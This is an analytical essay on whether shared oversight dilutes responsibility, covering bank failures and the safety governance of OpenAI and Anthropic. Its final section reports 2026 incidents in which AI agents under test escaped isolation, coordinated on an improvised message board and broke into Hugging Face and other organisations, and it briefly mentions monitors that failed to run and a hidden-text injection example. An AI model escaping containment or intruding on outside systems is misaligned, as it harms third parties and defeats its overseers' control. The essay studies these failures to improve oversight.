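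The Commission may have had a stronger case against the regulators' own arrangements. Under the Approved Persons Regime, the FSA had to approve people before they could take certain jobs in finance. The Commission found that the regime gave a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals", while in practice nobody had meaningful responsibilities. A list of approved people can be mistaken for a record of who is responsible for what.

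### Pay, status and expertise

If shared responsibility did not cause most of the trouble, financial incentives are the most obvious alternative. The FSA found that Corporate's targets encouraged staff to lend more, take greater credit risks, prefer optimism to prudence, and regard risk management as a constraint on the business. The Commission found similar problems across British banking, where bonuses rewarded short-term growth and some senior executives didn't know how strongly their schemes encouraged mis-selling. It also thought large banks took excessive risks because they expected taxpayers to rescue them.

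These incentives would have affected a bank however many overseers it had. They can also explain why warnings failed, which diffusion of responsibility can't easily do. At HBOS some people did raise the problem, and those who earned their bonuses from lending had little reason to listen.

Low status has a similar effect on the people giving the warnings. A risk officer may notice a bad loan, believe that stopping it is her job, and still lose the argument to someone who earns far more for the bank. If she says nothing the next time, an outsider could think she was leaving the problem to somebody else.

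HBOS's group managers illustrate the third explanation, missing expertise, which may have been common in the United States too. In about 69% of the yearly observations in a sample of large American banks from 1995 to 2010, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance. An overseer who can't judge a loan has to trust someone who can, often the person who made it.

These weaknesses can also make diffusion of responsibility worse. Overseers have less to gain from starting an argument they expect to lose, and if they doubt their own judgement, they have more reason to assume that another overseer knows better. So the explanations are compatible. But better pay schemes, more authority for risk officers and more knowledgeable directors would help even if nobody in a bank relied on anyone else, so they are safer remedies than removing a layer.

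### Banks with stronger risk functions

The American figures come from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which covers both banks that survived and banks that got into trouble. The sample was 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management. Four of the six items concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average.

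They then measured each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about twelve days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the whole period.

Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it. Scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of risk management in 2005 and 2006 was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. These banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits. From 1995 to 2010, a similar difference in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, or 13.2% lower when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself at different times. For the average bank, those last two differences would mean losing 4.4% or 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%.

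Banks with strong risk officers were safer than other banks. If traders became much more reckless whenever a strong risk officer oversaw them, these banks should have been no safer, or even less safe. Some people may still have become less careful, but if the stronger risk management really caused the difference in safety, that effect was probably too small to cancel the benefit.

That last condition is hard to establish because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of this. Banks that had done badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out the influence of fixed differences in culture, but a bank may also become more cautious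 and change both things at once. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli consider the effects of culture and risk management very difficult to separate.

The result also depends on how one adjusts for other differences between banks. In the raw data, the index had no statistically significant link to tail risk the following year. Larger banks tended to have stronger risk management, and the very largest also had more tail risk, so a simple comparison could hide a benefit. But although banks with a higher index seemed at first to own fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, this difference became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant after a fuller adjustment for size.

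Even if the effect is real, the study measures the strength of the second line, not the number of lines. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, but in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks. Differences in the index after 2008 therefore had to come from how much power the risk officer had and how active and experienced the committee was. The study is good evidence that low status and missing expertise are harmful, but weaker evidence about whether a fourth overseer would help.

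Banks whose boards had more independent directors with financial experience tended to have weaker risk management, which suggests that banks treat different kinds of oversight as substitutes. Perhaps these boards trusted themselves to notice problems, which would be a form of reliance at the level of the whole bank. Or banks without such directors may have needed a stronger risk officer.

### Why failures alone are a poor test

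Suppose there are 1,000 banks and 960 of them use the three lines model, about the same share as among financial institutions in the 2021 survey of German-speaking countries. Suppose also that the model works well, so that 5% of the banks using it fail, compared with 10% of the others. Then 48 banks with the model and 4 without it would fail. An inquiry would find that 92% of the failed banks used the model, even though it had halved the risk of failure.

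An inquiry would probably find blurred responsibilities in many of these banks too. But Zhivitskaya also found "blurred boundaries" between the lines in firms that were still in business. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020) found the same in *Blurred lines*, for which they interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. If blurring is common in banks that survive, finding it in a failed bank does little to explain why that bank failed. To blame blurring, an inquiry would have to show that it was worse there, or that it affected the particular risk that caused the losses.

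Evidence from failures also leaves out the occasions when oversight worked. When a risk officer talks a lender out of a bad loan, there is no loss to investigate. The accountancy body ACCA argues that the collapses of the investment firm Archegos and of Silicon Valley Bank owed more to how staff behaved than to flaws in the design of policies or processes. This may be true, but it is also based on failures. Nor does it rule out diffusion of responsibility, since relying too much on a colleague is a behavior too.

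Other evidence supports Schuett's suggestion that firms implement the model too differently for comparisons to mean much. Many front-line staff told Soin and colleagues that their risk management practices predated the three lines at their firms, and that only the labels were new. Other banks have changed the arrangement repeatedly. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among the many that added intermediate lines or assigned staff by activity instead of department. Some banks put risk controllers inside the first line and found that this was expensive and left the line top-heavy. A bank without the label may therefore oversee risk in much the same way as a bank with it.

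A law that forces some banks to add an overseer offers a better comparison, because then cautious banks are not the only ones that add one. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, required larger banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. But as *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* points out, banks might comply with such a law while regarding the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". A study could then find that the new overseers made no difference simply because they existed in little more than name.

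## Who is responsible for catching risks at companies that build advanced AI?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have largely designed their own oversight. In 2022, Schuett found that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs seemed to have adopted the three lines model, though the big companies had internal auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published documents that set out who approves a new model and who oversees the approval. Outsiders can tell from these documents which duties two bodies hold and which nobody holds, but not how carefully anyone does the work.

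### OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the risks the company considers most serious. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) also gave the committee authority to delay a major release until the company has resolved any safety concerns.

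One group advises and another decides, but both leadership and the committee can stop a release. This makes the committee a backup that knows what leadership has decided. Leadership might approve a doubtful model because the committee could still block it, and the committee might let the model through because leadership is closer to the facts. But a committee that reviews the model independently could catch a mistake that leadership had strong commercial reasons to make.

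It is less clear who assesses the risks in the first place. In a beta version of the framework, OpenAI gave this work to a Preparedness team, which would test models, monitor and forecast risks, and report to the advisory group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, the work may have gone to people who know exactly what they are responsible for, or to several teams that each think another team is responsible. People outside the company can't easily tell which of these happened, or whether anything changed.

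OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 blog post, describes a safety review that every model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. If OpenAI means "may" literally, somebody has to choose which cases the group sees, and that choice could matter more than the group's advice on them. But the wording could just be loose, because the Preparedness Framework gives the group a firmer role.

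The rules are also changing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the April 2025 edition. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how it meets new laws. This document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for the company's own approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another edition of the framework.

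The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, divides responsibility by place. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI Ireland's board also oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". Systemic risks here are risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

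Two sets of directors therefore oversee a model sold in both Dublin and San Francisco, the Irish board and the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Their legal roles differ, so neither is formally redundant. But because both oversee the same model, an Irish director could reasonably assume that the Foundation's committee had studied it more closely. OpenAI sends material changes to the framework to both bodies "for oversight" but does not require either to approve them.

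OpenAI handles the job of proposing changes better. The advisory group, the executive leadership and five senior officers, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, can all propose an update. The legal department also has to determine which updates are necessary, so one department must act even if everyone else waits for someone to propose a change.

The framework also has a gap in its coverage of manipulation. It lists four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for all of them except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has no risk tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. This could be the right decision, since an influence campaign depends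 on what many users do over time. But an overseer reviewing a model before release has much less basis for judging the risk of manipulation than of cyberattacks.

By contrast, OpenAI has plenty of advisers on cyberattacks. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, in addition to the advisory group and any outside experts it consults.

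### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, the ninth since September 2023, took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks it should go ahead with them.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write the report. Other staff then look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to balance the public's interests against those of Anthropic's shareholders.

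Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. If both must agree, the officer has a veto and can catch risks the chief executive misses. This protection depends on how free the officer is to use the veto. In the three lines model, the board hires and fires the head of audit, but Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

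The officer's other duties include overseeing how staff carry out the policy, making sure it has enough resources, interpreting it, proposing changes to it and receiving complaints about breaches of it. Giving these duties to one person should leave nobody at Anthropic in doubt about whom to ask, but it also means the officer would often be judging work that he or she had overseen. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and by requiring that a board member receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

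The board and the Trust usually hear about a decision after the fact, and their approval is required in only one case. Both must approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's reasoning for going ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that other companies are already creating similar risks, so its own model would add little. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February 2026 version, describes the approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. Since the officer interprets the policy, the officer probably decides whether the role was major. One of the two people making the decision would therefore help determine whether it needs anyone else's approval.

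### Who can call for an outside review

Anthropic must commission an outside review if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the published version omits too much.

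A declaration from any one of the four is enough, which is safer than requiring a majority. But this arrangement resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because each can leave an awkward declaration to the others, and none has a duty to compare the two versions of the report. The Trust is the most natural volunteer because it has less to lose from a critical review than the chief executive. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position by giving it the power to request an outside review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

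Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees, and notes that they could raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. These employees are like a large crowd of bystanders. If the personal downside of objecting were a fifth as large as the benefit, the volunteer's dilemma formula would put the chance that nobody objects at about 20%. If anonymous reporting reduced the downside to a twentieth of the benefit, that chance would be about 5%. Large groups have usually done better than this in experiments, but the comparison still suggests that making objections safer could help more than adding another hundred readers.

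When there is an outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and Trust consider a report. For now, the board, the Trust and the reviewers all depend heavily on the same report, so a mistake in it by Anthropic's experts could mislead them all, much as late transfers of bad loans misled the overseers of HBOS. The board and Trust have some protection because they also receive the staff's criticisms, and reviewers can ask questions and must judge whether the report contains enough information.

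### Shared duties and missing ones

This table sets out the duties at the two companies, as their documents describe them.

| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Preparedness team in the beta framework; reports conflict on what became of it | Internal experts |
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts where OpenAI asks them | Internal critics and, usually, outside experts (two holders) |
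| Decide | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (two holders) |
| Stop a release | Leadership and the board committee (two holders) | Chief executive and officer (two holders); the board and Trust too if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Oversee the decision | Board committee, and the Irish board for EU purposes (two holders) | Board and Trust (two holders) |
| Check that staff followed the rules | OpenAI, in a yearly assessment of its governance framework | Internal review, and an outside reviewer about once a year (two holders) |
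| Judge independently whether decisions were sound | No permanent holder in the governance framework | No permanent holder; outside review under certain conditions |

The most important gap is in the last row. Anthropic's yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The auditor in the purchasing example did the same kind of work. Such checks do find problems. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. The weak tests were the more serious problem, and a reviewer would need technical knowledge to notice them.

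Neither company's document names an owner for each risk. Anthropic specifies who writes the report on biological weapons but not who must keep that risk low from day to day. OpenAI's governance framework has no list of risk owners, although it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. The published documents make it much easier to find out who approves a risk than who manages it, though both companies may well keep lists of risk owners internally.

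Another duty belongs to no one at any company. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, if AI systems could automate research, it thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile state couldn't steal the models and even the chief executive couldn't misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

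Each company can point to the others, which resembles diffusion of responsibility. But the volunteer's dilemma doesn't describe the situation as Anthropic sees it, because one person who phones the police can save a victim, while one company that pauses might make the world less safe. If Anthropic is right, the remedy is an authority over all developers, and it recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's arguments are good enough. If it is wrong, its argument gives every developer an excuse to carry on. Anthropic has partly limited that excuse by promising to delay as necessary if it has a significant lead with such a model and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe.

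### Overseers from outside

Governments have started to add their own layers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assign four duties: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. These roughly match the roles of the board and the three lines. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to meet binding obligations that have applied under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. OpenAI has publicly assigned the oversight to its Irish board, but its governance framework is much less specific about the other three duties.

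Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Until then, much of the outside scrutiny depends on promises. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). OpenAI already had a board committee, so it could meet that part of the accord without adding anyone.

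Anthropic and OpenAI also made a more unusual promise. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On November 16 OpenAI named four organisations for the first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
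- METR will make two assessments, of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and of monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These tasks overlap a little, since both Apollo and METR will examine whether monitoring works. But each organisation has its own assignment, which should make it harder for any of them to assume that another is doing its job. The greater danger is that some risks are assigned to none of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The four new overseers therefore add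 little protection against, for example, customers who use a released model to manipulate voters.

Someone adding up layers of oversight could also easily count these overseers twice, by listing the September pledge and the White House accord separately, although the same four organisations are doing the work for both. ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi suspects that OpenAI cited the accord because it is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

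The assessors' access is narrower than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

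Zhivitskaya warned that overseers may not notice such limits, but Apollo knows about them and can tell the public. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and that OpenAI has agreed to let it describe the conditions and limitations of its work. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

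Giving overseers the right to describe their own blind spots directly counters a false sense of security. HBOS's overseers would have been more useful if each of their reports had begun with a list of what the bank had not let them see. But this works only if somebody reads the list, and a board may instead take reassurance from the fact that four respected organisations have looked.

### Schuett's case for three lines

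Under Schuett's proposal, the managers who develop particular products would own the AI risks, or at a research lab, the senior researchers who lead projects. The executive in charge of products or research would have final responsibility. A risk team and a legal team would support and challenge these owners, and a chief risk officer would be responsible for the whole process. Internal auditors would check everyone else's work and report to the board.

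Schuett argues that gaps in coverage can arise when a risk has no owner, when two teams each wrongly believe the other has dealt with it, or when its owner lacks the skill, information or time to manage it. He thinks the three lines would reduce these gaps by giving the risk to the people closest to it, providing them with expert help, and having auditors search for what everyone else has missed. He also expects auditors to find safeguards that seem sound but fail in practice, and to give directors information that doesn't come from the managers they oversee.

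Schuett considers the objection that AI companies have few gaps, or only minor ones. He replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events, contains moderate and severe cases, and that gaps plausibly contributed to some of them, but he grants that nobody has public data on this. The reply is fairly weak, because a company can cause a serious incident even when everyone knows who owns the risk, if the owner makes a mistake. He also accepts that the model needs able and willing people to succeed, so it is unclear how much of any improvement would come from the model itself.

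Schuett acknowledges that his discussion is theoretical and relies on what seems plausible. He notes that even good evidence from other industries might not apply to AI companies, because they concentrate on research and their products carry a wider range of risks. The studies of internal audit that he cites are of limited help. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This result doesn't show whether the audits made the units safer or only made managers feel safer.

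His view on duplication is nearly the opposite of the slogan. He thinks overlapping work can waste money, but he wants companies to err on the side of too much coverage for catastrophic risks. The redundancy formula supports this view as long as the overseers don't reduce their effort too much or all miss the same risks.

He raises concerns about diffusion of responsibility twice. He advises against splitting final responsibility for risk between two or more executives, because this can dilute it. He also advises big technology companies against creating a separate risk team for AI, since they already have risk teams whose duties they could expand. Both concerns are plausible, but he offers no measurements to support them.

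These warnings apply only partly to today's companies. His advice about executives concerns who owns a risk, such as the head of research or the head of products. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer instead share an approval, which is safer if each can refuse but more dangerous if each treats the other's signature as sufficient. His warning about a separate team doesn't cover research labs without a risk department, which he thought could reasonably set one up, so OpenAI's Preparedness team was consistent with his advice. The warning does apply to companies like Google, which already have large risk and audit departments.

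Schuett's proposal would add most in the third line, internal audit. In 2022 he wrote that research labs usually had no internal auditors and would have to appoint at least one person to the role. Anthropic has since added a yearly outside review and OpenAI has brought in its four assessors, but Schuett thinks outside auditors should complement internal audit, not replace it. They may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and they usually see a company only at one moment in time. OpenAI's assessors partly address the first two problems because they will work inside the company. But Apollo's assessment will still cover only four months, and OpenAI will keep training models after Apollo's team leaves. A permanent auditor who reported to the board could also check whether anyone had acted on Apollo's findings.

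### "Someone else's job"

In *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) are more pessimistic about dividing the work. They imagine an AI system built by three departments or separate companies, where one develops the model, another tests it and a third handles security. They argue that some ethical duties will then always be "someone else's job". If the system discriminates, the testers can say they didn't build it, and the developers that they were only asked for a model that worked.

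They compare this division with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework has four functions: to set policies for managing risk (GOVERN), identify the risks (MAP), assess them (MEASURE) and deal with them (MANAGE). These functions don't correspond to the steps of building a system. Since the units are organised around those steps, a function such as fostering a culture of safety can end up with no unit responsible for it.

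This claim is narrow. The paper's table of the engineering process lists six steps, from collecting data to maintaining the finished system, and at least two of the three units have work to do in each, so no step is left uncovered. The gaps are in duties that belong to the whole project, such as obeying the law or managing outside suppliers. The discrimination example is about excuses units make after the event, which they can make even if they all tested carefully for bias.

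Swaminathan and Danks propose that the units sign "joint accountability agreements" that set out each unit's ethical duties, the standards it must meet, how others will monitor it, and what happens if it fails. For example, they suggest that the developers take most of GOVERN, MAP and MEASURE, the testers take MEASURE and MANAGE, and the security unit takes parts of GOVERN and MANAGE. Three of the four functions would then have two units each, and part of MAP, if the suggestion is taken literally, would have none. Assigning duties to fill gaps can easily create overlap. The overlap may be better than a gap, because two units that both know they must measure a risk are likely to do better than none, but it would need the same safeguards as any other double check to keep the units from relying on each other.

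The argument is conceptual, and they don't test it on a real company. They also concede that a single body coordinating the whole effort could prevent the gaps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the Preparedness Framework, are close to this for catastrophic risks. For the risks in these companies' frameworks, Schuett's concern about who exactly owns and checks them is therefore more pressing than the fear that no unit knows about them.

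Swaminathan and Danks may be closer to the truth about ordinary risks. The shopping assistant that buys the wrong thing because of hidden text is unlikely to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so it falls below the level at which boards, trusts and advisory groups become involved. Catching the problem then depends on the engineer and the safety reviewer agreeing who will look for it. This is harder if a different company has built the assistant on a frontier developer's model. The developer may expect its customer to test how the assistant handles web pages, while the customer may expect the developer to have trained the model to ignore hidden instructions. No chief risk officer has authority over both companies, and their contract may cover price and legal liability without mentioning hidden text. An agreement of the kind Swaminathan and Danks propose would be most useful here.

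## Did shared responsibility contribute to the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into another organisation's computers. Several teams or companies could have prevented each break-in, so diffusion of responsibility is an obvious suspect. But overseers can fail together for many other reasons. The explanation fits an incident only if three conditions hold:

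- Two or more parties had the same duty.
- At least one of them relied on another to carry it out.
- Someone holding the duty alone would probably have acted.

If the parties did not share a duty, either no one held it or one party made a mistake. If they shared a duty but did not rely on each other to carry it out, they made separate mistakes. If a party holding the duty alone would also have done nothing, sharing it made no difference.

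Reliance is the hardest of these to establish. People who check less carefully because a colleague is also checking often don't notice it, and those who do are unlikely to write it down. An incident can therefore involve diffusion even if it fails the test on the public evidence. Most of that evidence also comes from the companies, which have legal and commercial reasons to choose their words carefully.

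### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security flaws. OpenAI meant them to have no access to the internet or to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

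OpenAI's staff had at least three earlier warnings, which the company describes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
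- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut it down that day, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7 with a rebuilt version. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

The agents were back on the internet by July 8. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents a day later.

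Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. But only one team is known to have noticed it then, and OpenAI has not identified the team or explained whom the team told. The team may have reported the problem to security staff and relied on them to handle it. It may instead have thought the behaviour was a harmless oddity and told nobody, which would be an error of judgement rather than reliance. Or it may have sent a report that somebody else lost.

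The team and the security staff may not have had the same duty. OpenAI admits that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Researchers might see a model behaving strangely and not think of it as a security breach, while security staff might see a breach and have no interest in what the agents were writing to each other. This would be a gap between two jobs, like the one between the engineer and the safety reviewer in the purchasing example.

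Diffusion of responsibility explains the decision on June 27 least well. The on-call staff investigated the alert, found its source and made a decision. They may have trusted the technical barriers to hold, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they left the matter to a colleague. They seem to have misjudged how serious it was.

The third condition has the most support. Someone who knew about all three warnings would have had a much stronger reason to stop the tests than someone who knew about one. However, this argument is mainly about information, because splitting work between teams can also split up the evidence, even if every team does its own part diligently without relying on the others.

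Three missed warnings are weak evidence of reliance because they could be a coincidence. If each warning had an independent 50% chance of leading somebody to stop the tests, all three would fail one time in eight.

#### Other explanations for the attack

Missing monitoring explains at least as much as shared responsibility does. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its existing automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had studied the incident and made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The alert on June 27 also shows that staff can receive a warning and let a test continue.

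OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (Associated Press, via WTOP News, 2026) that talk of a rogue AI deflects some criticism from the company, since "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". That decision would have been just as risky if one person had been in charge of everything.

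The test itself was another cause. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble without changing who oversaw the agents.

Haste is another possible explanation. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a service. But it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and a careful team might have thought that was enough.

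OpenAI concedes that it handled the warnings badly, although its two accounts from August 26 differ slightly. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and in the shorter account that they "should have". It did not explain in either account why they didn't.

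METR's investigation can't settle this question. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the incidents in training, which included the first warning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

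METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes questions that are largely about the agents: what they did, which safeguards were active, and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. To test for diffusion of responsibility, investigators would also have to ask staff what each had thought the others were doing, and internal messages might help. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

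### The tests run with Irregular

The next group of incidents involved Irregular, a company that AI developers use to test their models' hacking abilities. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations during testing with Irregular. A case involving Google's Gemini also arose in an Irregular test.

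eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* counts the Hugging Face attack among these incidents. This looks doubtful, because OpenAI describes that attack as coming from internal tests in its own research environment. The failures were also different. As EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) explains, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and had to break out, whereas a configuration mistake had left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet all along.

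Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests in which they had been told they had no internet access. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April, so the mistake went unnoticed for months. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to EDRM.

Meta was the most direct about blame. It attributed its case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had inadvertently given the model internet access, according to a statement Willison quotes from CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the same evaluation problem as in the earlier cases, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor reported Irregular's position that nobody had seen a "sandbox escape or a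 sophisticated cyber action", and that it had no "current open issues".

Irregular does not seem to dispute that something was wrong with the test, but neither side has publicly said who was responsible for making sure the machines were offline. eSecurity Planet describes Irregular's job as running realistic exercises and giving the models targets and tools. That job could have included isolating the machines, or each developer could have kept that task for itself.

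If Irregular alone had to isolate the machines, that narrow duty was not shared, so the case fails the first condition and is instead a mistake by a sole holder. In a wider sense the developers still shared a duty, because a company that owns a dangerous model remains responsible for its risks even if it hires a tester. Under the three lines model, first-line managers likewise keep responsibility for a risk however many specialists help them.

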